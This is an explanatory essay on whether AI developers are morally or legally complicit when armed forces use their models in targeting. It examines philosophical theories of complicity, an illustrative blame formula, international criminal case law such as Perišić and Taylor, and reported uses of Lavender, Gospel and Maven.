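# Moral and legal complicity of AI developers in military harms

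## What is complicity, and how do AI models reach armed forces?

Complicity is responsibility for someone else's wrong that comes from contributing to it. Familiar examples are the lookout at a robbery and the clerk who supplies a forged passport. The question of complicity now also arises for companies that train AI models, because armed forces use those models to help choose what to attack. In *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), a briefing from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Laura Bruun and Marta Bo cite reports that industry-supplied AI was used in attacks in Gaza, Iran, Ukraine and Venezuela, though they note that few cases have been publicly reported so far.

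Several parties usually stand between the company that trains a model and the attack in which it is used. A company trains a general model, which can summarise a contract or an intelligence report. A contractor builds that model into a targeting tool. The tool lists a building as a recommended target, an analyst accepts the recommendation, and an officer orders the strike. Suppose the building is full of families, and the officer knows that no military advantage could justify killing them. The officer is then the principal, meaning the person, group or state that commits the wrong to which others contribute. The company that trained the model is the developer, and the contractor is the integrator. Either may be an accomplice, someone who shares responsibility for the principal's wrong by having contributed to it, depending on what they did and what they knew.

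The tool in this chain is a decision-support system, software that analyses data and recommends whom or what to attack but leaves a person to give the order. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, argue that human control over such systems often looks more procedural than substantive, because operators work under time pressure and tend to trust the system's output. Even so, a person gives the order, and the idea of complicity starts from that person.

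### A wrong that belongs to someone else

In Anglo-American criminal law, a person who helps with a murder is liable for the murder itself, not for a separate crime of complicity. *Complicity* (Bazargan-Forward, 2017) calls this liability derivative, because it depends on the principal's liability, and distinguishes it from vicarious liability. Vicarious liability can fall on people who did nothing wrong, purely because of a formal relationship such as a parent's to a child. An accomplice does wrong by contributing, on purpose or knowingly, to someone else's crime. On this account, if the officer in the chain committed no wrong, the developer has nothing to be complicit in, however much its model contributed to the deaths.

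Complicity differs from causing harm directly. If a faulty guidance chip sends a missile into a house that nobody chose to hit, its manufacturer has caused the harm without going through anyone's decision to do wrong. A developer whose model recommends the house as a target to an officer contributes, if at all, through the officer's choice. Gardner (2007) draws the same distinction in *Complicity and Causality*, where he argues that principals and accomplices both make a difference to what happens, but accomplices do so through principals.

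In *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2017) treat people who carry out a wrong together as co-principals, each fully responsible for it. They treat complicity as a secondary contribution, which can be greater or smaller depending, for instance, on how close it was to the wrong and whether it was reversible. Engineers who joined officers in planning an unlawful bombing would probably be co-principals. Most suppliers do nothing like this, but an accomplice does not need a shared plan. Bazargan-Forward gives the example of a passer-by with a grudge against a bank who sees a robbery under way and distracts the approaching police. The robbers never learn of the help, yet the law can treat the passer-by as an accessory.

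Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and it does not require anyone else to have done wrong. A developer that skipped basic tests and shipped a model that mistakes ambulances for missile launchers could be negligent even if every soldier who relied on it behaved properly. Complicity requires a state of mind directed at the principal's wrong. Lawyers disagree about whether the helper must have wanted the crime to succeed or only known that the help would enable it.

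### Blame, liability and who bears them

Mellema (2011), in *Legal versus Moral Complicity*, argues that moral complicity is broader than legal complicity, unless one is a strict consequentialist. If that is right, a company that wins in court may still deserve blame for what its customer did. Critics in public debate also often make the mistake of concluding that a company is guilty of war crimes because it helped, without checking what the crime requires.

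International criminal law deals mainly with individuals. *Penal Repression of Serious Violations of International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that people are responsible for the war crimes they commit, and that commanders are also responsible for war crimes they order and for those of subordinates they fail to restrain or punish. The International Criminal Court tries only natural persons, so it could in principle try a chief executive but not a corporation.

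States carry most of the other duties. They answer for what their armed forces do, and they must investigate war crimes that their nationals or forces allegedly committed. According to Opinio Juris' *Outsourcing Military AI to Private Tech Companies Compared to Other Privatisation* (2026), the general view is that the international rules directly bind the client state and not the company that supplies it. Gauld (2025), in *Corporate Responsibility and Accountability in Armed Conflict*, finds few corporate obligations in international law and even less enforcement. A company's legal exposure therefore comes largely from national law. Bruun and Goussac (2026) warn, however, that states may rely on industry to make military AI "lawful by design" and neglect their own part of the work.

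### The rules of war

International humanitarian law governs how war is fought, regardless of who started it. ICRC (2017) summarizes three of its rules that come up in nearly every argument about AI targeting.

- Distinction: the parties must tell civilians and civilian objects apart from combatants and military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A civilian loses this protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities.
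- Proportionality: even against a lawful target, an attack is forbidden if it is likely to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions: attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and give effective warning where circumstances permit.

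A decision-support system can affect distinction by labelling a man as a militant, and proportionality by estimating how many neighbours will die with him. It can also weaken verification if the analyst has only seconds to look at the label.

ICRC's *Definition of War Crimes* explains that a breach of these rules is a war crime only if it is serious, which usually means that it endangers protected people or objects or offends important values. The Yugoslavia tribunal gave the example of a soldier taking a loaf of bread as a breach that is not serious enough. The person must also have acted wilfully, which covers intent and recklessness, though the exact mental element varies from crime to crime. Making civilians the object of an attack qualifies as a war crime even if the weapon malfunctions and misses them. Civilians, including engineers and executives, can also commit war crimes.

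The proportionality rule forbids attacks likely to cause excessive harm, but breaking it is a war crime only if the attacker launches the attack *knowing* that the harm will be clearly excessive. An army can therefore kill civilians unlawfully, for instance through careless checking, without anyone in it being a war criminal. The American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 may be such a case.

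### Four supply arrangements

How a military gets an AI model affects what the developer can know and do about the military's use of it.

One route is a custom system, which a company builds for military use from the start. The standard example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, beginning with software that searched drone footage for possible militant hideouts. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Google was an early technology partner and withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. A company that builds such a system can hardly claim it didn't know what kind of customer it had.

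With a hosted service, the model runs on the provider's servers and the customer uses it over a network. Microsoft's cloud business with the Israeli military, including the intelligence division Unit 8200, is the best-known case. Because the provider runs the servers, it can suspend the service.

A third way to supply a model to armed forces is to run a copy on a closed network, because militaries do not send secret intelligence to an ordinary commercial cloud. In November 2024 Palantir, a data-integration company, announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks through Palantir's AI platform. CSIS describes Anthropic as the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on classified networks.

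Finally, a developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to China's People's Liberation Army had used Llama, the open-weights model of the American company Meta, to build a military intelligence tool named ChatBIT. Meta's terms prohibited military use. In such cases the developer has no contract with the user and may not learn of the use until the press reports it.

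Real systems mix these arrangements. Palantir's Maven software, a custom military system, has run Claude on a closed network. Bruun and Bo expect many military AI products to need constant monitoring and updates from their suppliers while armies are using them, which gives a company a continuing part in the operation after delivery.

### What the public record holds

The most detailed allegations concern software that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, developed and the Israeli military used in Gaza. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 and Local Call, reported that the army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight and a permissive policy on casualties. According to press reports compiled by Scharf and Bazzy, Lavender scores Palestinians from 1 to 100 for their similarity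 to Hamas operatives, using signs such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant or often changing phones. Anyone above a threshold, which the army moved up and down, became a target. The system reportedly flagged as many as 37,000 men at first, with an error rate of up to ten percent, which would mean about 3,700 men were listed by mistake if the ten percent rate held across the whole list.

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, identifies buildings as targets, while Lavender identifies people. Gospel combines satellite and drone imagery with communications and patterns of behaviour, and reportedly raised the number of targets identified from tens a year to hundreds a day. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that this speed multiplied the strikes and also made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions.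 *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis that finds Lavender violates international humanitarian law. The Israeli military told the Guardian in 2024 that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that the military used no AI system to identify terrorist operatives. The figures above come from journalists' sources, and no court has tested them.

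A military unit built both systems, so they are poor evidence about commercial developers. Technology companies do have some indirect influence. Scharf and Bazzy cite Avi Hasson, an Israeli technology executive, who credited reservists from Meta, Google and Microsoft with bringing the army know-how and access to key technologies. But employing a reservist is different from contracting to supply the army, and an employer may know nothing of how the army uses the reservist's expertise.

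Less evidence is available for Ukraine and Venezuela. *Global powers are grappling with 'responsible' use of military AI*, an article on johansen.se, describes both Russia and Ukraine as using AI to sift satellite imagery, drone surveillance and social media to help find and engage targets. According to press reports that CSIS cites, American forces used Claude through an unspecified Palantir system in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president. The reports do not establish what Claude contributed.

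Palantir is the main integrator of the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The system combines many intelligence feeds into one map. At the American command for the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite or drone video with a yellow box. In the same interface, a user can select a target, compare the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which had used more than 2,000.

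Language models such as Claude came later. They let analysts query the data in ordinary language and can search for patterns across thousands of detections. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance, and produce new lists once damage reports come in.

American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and they struck 13,000 in 38 days. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Maven was used in almost all of the American strikes. A Pentagon official told a conference that the number of Maven users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At one point in the campaign, daily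 use reached about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*.

These figures show heavy use, but they cannot be used to link a particular death to a particular model. Tokens used to summarise a supply report count the same as tokens used to rank targets, and the Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what this use produced in Iran. Hudson, a critic of the campaign, accepts that the reporting on Maven and Claude does not show that AI independently chose every target, or that every strike AI supported was unlawful. After a dispute over its usage terms, Anthropic is no longer the Pentagon's sole supplier of such models on classified networks, and SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide theirs.

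## When is someone who helps with a wrong morally to blame for it?

The public record does not link any particular death in Iran to a particular model, so a developer can argue that a given strike would have happened without its model. Philosophers disagree about whether this reduces the developer's blame. Some think an accomplice must have causally contributed to the wrong, others think taking part is enough, and others think blame comes in degrees and depends only partly on the size of the contribution.

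Suppose again that an officer orders a strike on a building full of families, knowing that nothing could justify it. The army's targeting tool contains a language model from a company that sells the same model on the same terms to hospitals, banks and defence ministries. The company's managers have no wish to help anyone win a war. Whether the company is to blame for the deaths depends a good deal on which theory one accepts.

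### Contributing through someone else's choice

In 1985 the criminal lawyer Sanford Kadish published *Complicity, Cause and Blame*, an influential attempt to explain why the law needs a concept of complicity. He argues that one person's act doesn't cause another's free choice to kill in the way a thrown stone causes a window to break. So when the principal freely decides to kill, the helper has not caused the death, and the law needs the separate concept of complicity to hold the helper responsible. In *Causeless complicity*, the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz (2007) reports that, on this view, causation and complicity are complementary ways of assigning blame. The helper's act must still be one that *could* have contributed to what the principal did.

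Gardner thinks this gives free will too much weight. Someone who pays a hitman causes the hitman to kill, which doesn't make the hitman any less responsible. The hitman might change his mind, but the wind might also change the path of a thrown ball. On Gardner's analysis, though, the payer has not killed the victim, because killing means causing death other than by contributing to a killing by someone else. The same applies to torturing and enslaving. A developer whose model put the house on the list has therefore not killed the family, however reliably its customers act on such lists.

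Unnecessary help is harder for a causal theory to explain. Suppose a burglar borrows tools but could easily have got in without them. Gardner answers that the lender has replaced a burglary he would not have contributed to with one he did contribute to. The two don't cancel out, because he has to answer only for the one he contributed to. He can cite the burglary that would have happened anyway only as a justification, and only if avoiding it was one of his reasons for lending the tools. For the same reason, Gardner is unsympathetic to arms dealers who say that a competitor would have made the sale.

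Kutz objects that almost anything makes a difference in this sense. If I say hello to a burglar on his way to a burglary, I make a difference because a burglary preceded by a greeting replaces one that wasn't. Gardner can reply that he counts only acts that assist the burglar, and a greeting doesn't. But then he has to explain how help the burglar didn't need assists him.

An American case from 1894 shows why Kutz prefers to speak of *potential* causation. The brothers-in-law of a judge named Tally were hunting a man called Ross, and Tally telegraphed an operator not to deliver a message that would have warned Ross. The hunters killed Ross. Nobody could show that the warning would have saved him, but the court held that a helper is guilty even so if he has deprived the victim of "a single chance of life".

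AI targeting is more like Tally's telegram than the burglar's tools. Suppose a tool cuts an analyst's review of each target from twenty minutes to twenty seconds. The analyst might have approved any given target after twenty minutes too, so the tool may not have changed the outcome. But it still removed a chance for someone to notice children in the courtyard.

Gardner and Kutz disagree most clearly about help that had no effect, such as a target recommendation that the analyst never opened. Gardner considers this a failed attempt to assist, which may be wrong but is not complicity, while Kutz thinks it can be complicity if the helper had the required state of mind. Outsiders can rarely tell which outputs an analyst read, so on Gardner's account a developer's complicity in a given strike will usually remain unproven, even where heavy use of its system makes it very likely that the system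 contributed to the campaign as a whole.

Gardner sets intention and knowledge aside as separate matters, so on his account a company that sells to everyone already has something to justify if its model assisted the officer, even if it is indifferent to the war. Kadish (1997) pays more attention to the helper's state of mind. In *Reckless Complicity*, he asks why Anglo-American law generally requires an accomplice to help intentionally, when it punishes people who recklessly cause a death themselves. He considers the worry that a looser rule would make ordinary business perilous, and finds it overstated. He concludes that the requirement really rests on an ethic of individualism, which holds that people are not responsible for the actions of others, and he calls that ethic deeply ingrained but problematic.

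Kadish's examples are a mother who leaves her baby with a boyfriend she knows has beaten it and a police officer who leaves his gun unattended in a playground in a high-crime area. Neither wants a crime to happen. He thinks punishing them could be defensible in principle if the penalty fit their recklessness, but he does not recommend a broad new crime. If he is right about where the intention requirement comes from, the law's reluctance to convict indifferent suppliers is weak evidence that they are morally blameless.

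### Taking part in what a group does

About 8,000 airmen took part in the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. In the book *Complicity* (2000), Kutz describes the raids as inhumane and strategically worthless, and thinks this was almost certainly apparent at the time. But the city would still have burned if any one airman had not taken part. Kutz says each of them could truthfully tell a survivor that he had not caused her suffering. If people are to blame only for the difference they make, then none of the airmen is to blame for burning the city.

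In *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz rejects that result. He argues that the airmen carried out the firebombing together, so each is accountable for all of it, not just for the few bombs he dropped. Under Kutz's Complicity Principle, which *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) sets out in full, a person who intentionally participates in a wrong is accountable for what the participants do together, "independently of the actual difference I make".

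A participatory intention makes someone a participant. This is the intention to do their part in achieving a collective end. In Kutz's example of a picnic, one person buys the wine and another the cheese, and neither purchase makes sense as part of a picnic unless each buyer is aiming at something they will do together. The airman likewise releases his bombs as his part of the raid.

The airman's excuse can also fail on causal grounds, because he can have helped burn the city even if it would have burned without him. If ten people push a car that six could move, all ten help move it. A philosopher who thinks accomplices must be causally involved can therefore still blame the airmen for Dresden. Kutz's account is more distinctive in explaining why a man who contributed very little is responsible for the whole fire.

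Kutz's view also covers people whose work is far from the violence. His *Causeless complicity* applies it to the US government lawyers who wrote memoranda approving abusive interrogations after the September 11 attacks. The lawyers mostly made it easier to carry out a policy that others had chosen, and many of the abuses would probably have happened without their memoranda. Some of the memoranda may have been written after the acts they excused. An AI developer is often in a similar position, because it makes the war and the targets easier to pursue without choosing either.

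On the plain reading of Kutz's principle, however, a company that sells to everyone does not seem complicit, even if it knows how the army will use its product. A shopkeeper who sells a group wine for its picnic may know what the bottle is for, but he does not intend to further the group's aim, and neither does a company that treats the army as one customer among thousands.

Two of Kutz's own examples weaken that defence. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines for sale to poor countries. He may be sceptical of the company's ends, but Kutz counts him as complicit because he interacts with it constantly. Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, works in a university laboratory with Defense Department funding, developing a technology that will probably be used in weapons. She says she only works in the lab, but Kutz replies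 that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project.

Both work inside the project, while a developer may be an outside supplier. But if a developer's staff keep updating a model while an army is using it, as Bruun and Bo expect, the developer looks more like the engineer than the shopkeeper.

Pauer-Studer objects to Kutz's suggestion that Miriam could not psychologically sustain her denial, because people who are good at rationalising can sustain almost any denial. Pauer-Studer would instead ask whether a person's description of their role is coherent, given the rules and aims of the practice they take part in. That test suits companies, because their states of mind are hard to establish. A firm that sells the army standard subscriptions can coherently say that it makes a general-purpose assistant, but that description is harder to maintain for a firm that has prepared a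 special version for classified networks and assigned engineers with security clearances to look after it.

Neither version settles which collective act the developer has joined. The Dresden raid was itself the wrong, so anyone who took part in it took part in the wrong. But an officer who bombs a house full of families during an otherwise lawful campaign does something the campaign did not require. A developer that supports the campaign has joined it, but showing that the developer has also joined the officer's crime takes a further argument. That argument is easier to make if such strikes are policy, or so common that supporting the campaign in practice means supporting them.

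### Blame by degrees

In *On complicity and compromise*, Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that someone who knowingly contributes to another's wrongdoing is complicit even if they neither share the wrongdoer's purpose nor act jointly with them. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, an article that applies their framework to fertility medicine, restates their minimum requirements for complicity as three conditions. The contribution must be neither involuntary nor accidental, and the helper must know, or be to blame for not knowing, both that the act contributes and that what it contributes to is wrong.

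How much blame follows depends on four factors. An online summary of the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the formula in symbols:

CB = (RF\*BF\*CF) + (RF\*SP)

CB is the pro tanto blameworthiness of the act of complicity, meaning how blameworthy the act is taken alone, before considering whether helping was the lesser evil.

BF, the badness factor, is how bad the principal's wrong is. Lepora and Goodin insist that it measures the wrong, not the wrongdoer's guilt. In their example, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots another woman, and he does. Jim has done the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress. By the same reasoning, a developer cannot lower its score by pointing out that the officer was young and frightened.

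The responsibility factor (RF) combines how voluntary the contribution was, whether the helper knew they were contributing, and whether they knew the principal's act was wrong. A helper who could and should have known either fact counts as knowing it. If any of the three is missing, RF and the whole score are zero. For example, a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but is not to blame for it.

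The contribution factor (CF) has more parts. Centrality is how essential the help was: a person who smuggles a rifle to an assassin is essential to the murder, while a back-up assassin who never fires is only potentially essential. Proximity is how close the help was to the harm in the causal chain. The other parts are whether the contribution is reversible, when it was made, whether the helper made the plan or took it from others, and how responsive the helper was to the principal's plan.

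Shared purpose (SP) depends on how far the helper's aims overlap with the wrongdoer's, how strongly the helper holds them, and how much they guide what the helper does.

Because CF does not appear in the second half of the formula, a person who fervently shares a murderer's purpose but does nothing would get a positive score. Lepora and Goodin avoid this by applying the formula only to accomplices, who must have made at least a potential causal contribution. BF is also missing from the second half, so sharing a shoplifter's purpose would add as much blame as sharing a mass murderer's, unless the scale for SP already allows for the difference.

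Some developers do too much to be mere accomplices. The online summary treats consultants who customise and install a biometric database, so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people, as co-principals in the wrong. A researcher who develops a better facial-recognition algorithm contributes to later harm, and may not be blameworthy at all. A company that builds a custom targeting tool could also be a co-principal if it designed the tool around an unlawful plan. The example below assumes that it did not.

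Suppose one company built the army's targeting tool. It knows that the tool selects people and buildings, and it has read credible reports of unlawful strikes. A second company trained a general model that an integrator has put into the same tool to tidy the wording of intelligence summaries. The second company knows that the army is a customer, and it could have found out more. Neither company wants civilians to die. If each factor is scored from 0 to 1, the two companies might score as follows for one unlawful strike.

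| Factor | Custom targeting tool | General model, minor component |
|---|---|---|
| Badness of the wrong (BF) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Responsibility (RF) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Contribution (CF) | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Shared purpose (SP) | 0 | 0 |
| Blameworthiness (CB) | 0.432 | 0.0225 |

The toolmaker's blame score is about 19 times the general developer's, mostly because the toolmaker contributed more. The general developer's score would rise from 0.0225 to 0.036 if it had known as much as the toolmaker, and to 0.27 if it had contributed as much.

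The numbers are invented, so the ratio of 19 applies only to this example. The ranking is more robust, because any formula in which blame rises with each factor would put the toolmaker first, since it scores at least as high on every factor.

The general developer's low score also comes from its model's minor role, not from the model being general. If the integrator used the model to rank targets, as commanders in the Iran war could do with Maven, CF might be 0.4 and the score 0.18, eight times higher, even though the developer had sold the same product on the same terms.

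Shared purpose can outweigh everything else. With an SP of 0.5, the general developer's score would rise from 0.0225 to 0.2725. For Lepora and Goodin, the purpose that counts is the *wrongful* one. Executives can want their country's army to win without wanting it to bomb families, so critics need more than a company's patriotic statements to prove shared purpose.

The table covers a single strike. The formula does not settle how to score a developer whose model plays a small part in many wrongs, but *On complicity and compromise* lists frequency among the factors that make a contribution greater or smaller. Simply adding the scores for twenty unlawful strikes would give the general developer 0.45, slightly more than the toolmaker's score for one. A supplier to several armies could therefore be seriously to blame even if it never contributed much to any single wrong.

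On this account, the company that sells to everyone is complicit if its model helped, or might have helped, with the wrong and the company knew or should have known of it. SP is zero because the company has no military aim, but the first half of the formula is unchanged.

### Is every supplier complicit?

An obvious objection to such a low standard is that it would make accomplices of so many contributors that calling a developer complicit would convey very little about it. The chip manufacturer also contributed to the strike, as did the power company, the volunteers who maintain an open-source library and the university that taught the engineers. Most of them could have guessed that some of their work would reach an army.

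Some philosophers accept much of this result. Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, argues that ordinary shoppers can be complicit in sweatshop labour, and prefers Lepora and Goodin's account to Kutz's as a way to show this. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026), which discusses AI targeting, goes further. It assigns personal responsibility to commanders, data scientists, software engineers and corporate executives, each of whom has to decide whether to act or resist. It adds that an official who oversees military aid may be personally complicit by staying silent.

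Lepora and Goodin would not count silence alone as complicity. In their scheme, a person who tacitly assents to a wrong, or forgives it afterwards, is complicit only if the assent contributes causally to it, as it might if the wrongdoers go on because they know that nobody will report them. This requirement excludes bystanders but not the power company. It also puts an official whose vote could stop a shipment in a different position from a member of the public who says nothing.

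The knowledge requirement excludes more helpers from blame. A helper is responsible only for what it could and should have found out, and nobody expects an electricity supplier to investigate how each customer uses the current. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) applies a similar limit to companies whose AI systems have no military purpose but are likely to be used in conflicts. It holds them responsible for four kinds of reasonably foreseeable outcome and proposes three technically feasible actions a developer can take to reduce or eliminate its responsibility.

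Foreseeability is a sensible limit on blame for makers of pencils and spreadsheets, but it protects the developers of leading AI models less and less, because each published account of military use makes the next use easier to foresee. "Eliminate" also seems too strong a word for any precaution that only makes misuse less likely. If the precaution fails, the developer has still contributed to the misuse, and may have known the risk better than anyone.

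Kadish gives a reason, based on probability, for not blaming remote suppliers. Each additional person who must choose to act before the harm occurs makes the harm less likely, until the risk is too small for the first person to count as reckless. If four people must each make the harmful choice and each is 50 percent likely to do so, the chance that all four will is about 6 percent. If each is 90 percent likely, the chance is about 66 percent. The lower figure might fit a chip sold on the open market, while the higher one is closer to a chain of contracts in which an integrator has promised to build a targeting tool and an army has promised to use it. Even with those contracts, the officer's decision to break the law may be far from certain.

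Help can also be too trivial to punish. Kadish imagines someone who knows that a driver is off to commit arson and shows him how to fasten his seat belt. The driver could have got that help anywhere, and it contributes too little to the arson to justify bringing in the criminal law. The helper may still deserve a little blame.

Treating complicity as a matter of degree answers the complaint better than any threshold does. The power company may be complicit to a degree too small to mention, while the toolmaker's share is large. But calling a company complicit then doesn't settle how much blame it deserves, so a critic also has to say how much the company contributed and what it knew.

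Proximity to the harm is one of the usual measures of how much a helper is to blame, but it is awkward to apply to AI developers. A chipmaker's part ends with delivery, months or years before a strike. A developer may have trained its model just as long ago, but the model's output can reach an analyst seconds before the order. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer is still contributing at that moment, but if it published the weights, its part ended when it put them online. The same output can therefore come from a near or a remote contributor, depending on how the developer supplied the model.

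The comparison with shoppers also fails in ways that count against developers. Lawford-Smith points out that consumers have no way to make decisions as a group, so if one of them proposed that "we" stop exploiting the poor, another could fairly ask who "we" are. A company, by contrast, has managers who can decide what it sells and to whom. A single shopper also usually knows little about how a particular shirt was made, and may well make no difference to the factory's orders. Only a handful of companies supply leading models to the Pentagon's classified networks, so each is a much larger part of the supply than any shopper is of the demand for shirts.

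## What does criminal law require before a supplier counts as an accomplice?

Moral blame comes in degrees, but a criminal court has to convict or acquit. Judges can give a minor accomplice a light sentence only after deciding that the person was an accomplice. To convict someone of aiding and abetting, as lawyers call this form of complicity, a prosecutor must prove that the principal committed a crime, that the accused did enough to help (the conduct element), and that the accused had the required state of mind (the mental element).

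The requirements depend on which court hears the case. The United Nations tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda and the Special Court for Sierra Leone applied customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider themselves bound by them. The International Criminal Court (ICC) applies the Rome Statute, the treaty that created it, whose wording requires more to convict a helper. National courts apply their own codes. Since the trials after the Second World War, they have tried nearly all the business people accused of helping war criminals.

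### A substantial effect on the crime

In 1998 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Anto Furundžija, a Bosnian Croat commander who kept questioning a woman while another soldier raped her. The judges surveyed the case law since 1945 and concluded that a person aids and abets by giving practical assistance, encouragement or moral support that has a substantial effect on the crime.

*Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) explains that the helper and the principal need no plan or agreement, and that the help can come from far away and long before the crime. A developer who creates a weapon system with the potential for unlawful use could therefore be responsible even if other people deploy it years later on another continent.

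The prosecutor also does not have to prove that the crime would not have happened without the help. The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges confirmed this in 2004 in the case of the Croat general Tihomir Blaškić. An executive therefore cannot rebut the charge just by showing that the officer would have found and bombed the house anyway.

Judges decide case by case what counts as "substantial". Dragan Jokić, the chief engineer of a Bosnian Serb brigade, sent excavators and their operators to dig mass graves for the men whom other soldiers were shooting after the fall of Srebrenica. Excavators are ordinary army equipment, but Jokić knew what these were being used for, and the tribunal convicted him of aiding and abetting the killings.

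By that measure, a model probably has a substantial effect on the crime if it ranks family homes as targets for officers who then unlawfully bomb them, but probably not if it only corrects the spelling in intelligence summaries. If the analyst never opened the model's recommendation, a prosecutor would have to show that it encouraged the strike in some other way. The law here is closer to Gardner, who treats help that had no effect as a failed attempt, than to Kutz.

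The Rome Statute does not say that an accomplice's help must be "substantial". Coco notes that the ICC's case law is less clear on this than that of the earlier tribunals, and cites scholars who would read that requirement into the statute. In a 2016 judgment on the bribing of witnesses for Jean-Pierre Bemba, a former Congolese vice-president, the trial judges found no minimum threshold in the text. If later judges agree, minor suppliers will be protected almost entirely by the mental element.

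### Helping an army or helping its crimes

In 2013 and 2014, international judges disagreed sharply about when supporting an army's campaign also counts as helping its crimes. The cases concerned men who had supplied armies other than their own.

Momčilo Perišić was chief of staff of the Yugoslav army from 1993 to 1998. He sent the Bosnian Serb army ammunition, fuel and officers, and Yugoslavia kept paying the officers' salaries. The Bosnian Serb army shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo for years, and in July 1995 its troops murdered thousands of men and boys from Srebrenica. In 2011 the trial judges convicted Perišić of aiding and abetting these crimes and sentenced him to 27 years in prison, but the appeals judges acquitted him in February 2013.

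The acquittal relied on a phrase from a 1999 appeal judgment in the case of Duško Tadić, which described an aider and abettor's acts as "specifically directed" to assisting a particular crime. Judges had paid the phrase little attention since, but the majority in Perišić required prosecutors to prove specific direction whenever the accused was far from the crime. They had to show that Perišić's supplies were aimed at the crimes rather than at the war in general, not only that he knew of the crimes and that his supplies made them easier. The Bosnian Serb army was fighting a war as well as committing atrocities, and the ammunition and fuel were compatible with lawful operations. Judge Liu Daqun dissented, warning that the requirement would let people who had knowingly made the gravest crimes possible escape liability.

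Seven months later, the appeals judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone refused to follow Perišić. Charles Taylor, then president of Liberia, had supplied rebels in Sierra Leone with arms, ammunition, fighters and satellite phones. The judges found no requirement of specific direction in customary law. They held that help of any kind was enough of a link if it had a substantial effect on the crimes, and they upheld his 50-year sentence.

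Taylor's lawyers had also argued that he helped a war effort and not its crimes. The judges rejected this partly on the facts. The rebels' strategy was to terrorise civilians, so anyone who kept them fighting was also helping them commit crimes.

In January 2014 a differently composed appeals bench of the Yugoslavia tribunal also rejected the Perišić test. The issue arose in the Šainović case, in the appeal of co-defendant Vladimir Lazarević, a general who had helped to expel Albanians from Kosovo. The judges held that requiring specific direction conflicted with customary international law and the tribunal's own earlier decisions. A week later the tribunal declined to reopen Perišić's acquittal, even though the acquittal had rested on that test.

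The reversal did affect Jovica Stanišić and Franko Simatović, two senior officials of Serbia's state security service. Trial judges had relied on the specific direction requirement when they acquitted both men in May 2013. The appeals judges later ordered a new trial, and in 2021 the tribunal's successor court convicted them.

Specific direction matters to AI developers because most of what they sell to armies has lawful uses. An army can use a model that searches intercepted messages to find an ammunition depot or a civilian family. Under the Perišić test, a company that supplied such a model to a regular army would nearly always avoid liability, however much its managers knew, as long as nobody adapted the model to the crimes. Under Taylor and Šainović, the managers would have to argue that they knew too little or that the model contributed too little to the crimes.

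Soldiers commit crimes in nearly every war, and a minister who sends shells to an ally knows it. The Perišić majority reasonably worried that if this knowledge were enough for liability, arming almost any army would be a crime. The requirement of a substantial effect already addresses much of this worry, as long as judges consider the effect on the crimes rather than on the war. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes, and ten of them are unlawful acts by individual officers. A company whose model supports the whole campaign may have had little effect on those ten crimes, and probably could not have known of them in advance. If the army bombs families as a matter of policy, the same support contributes directly to the crimes, as it did in Taylor's case.

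### Knowing about the crime and wanting to help it

Under the knowledge standard in customary law, a helper is liable if they know that their help assists the crime. Coco cites the Tadić appeal for the rule that the helper need only be aware of the crime's essential elements. In Blaškić, the judges added that a helper who knows that one of several crimes will probably be committed is liable for whichever one the principal commits. A supplier's executive could therefore be liable without knowing which house the army would bomb or when.

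The helper does not have to share the principal's motive either. Genocide, for instance, requires an intention to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such. Coco notes that a supplier without this intention can still aid and abet genocide if they are aware that the principal has it.

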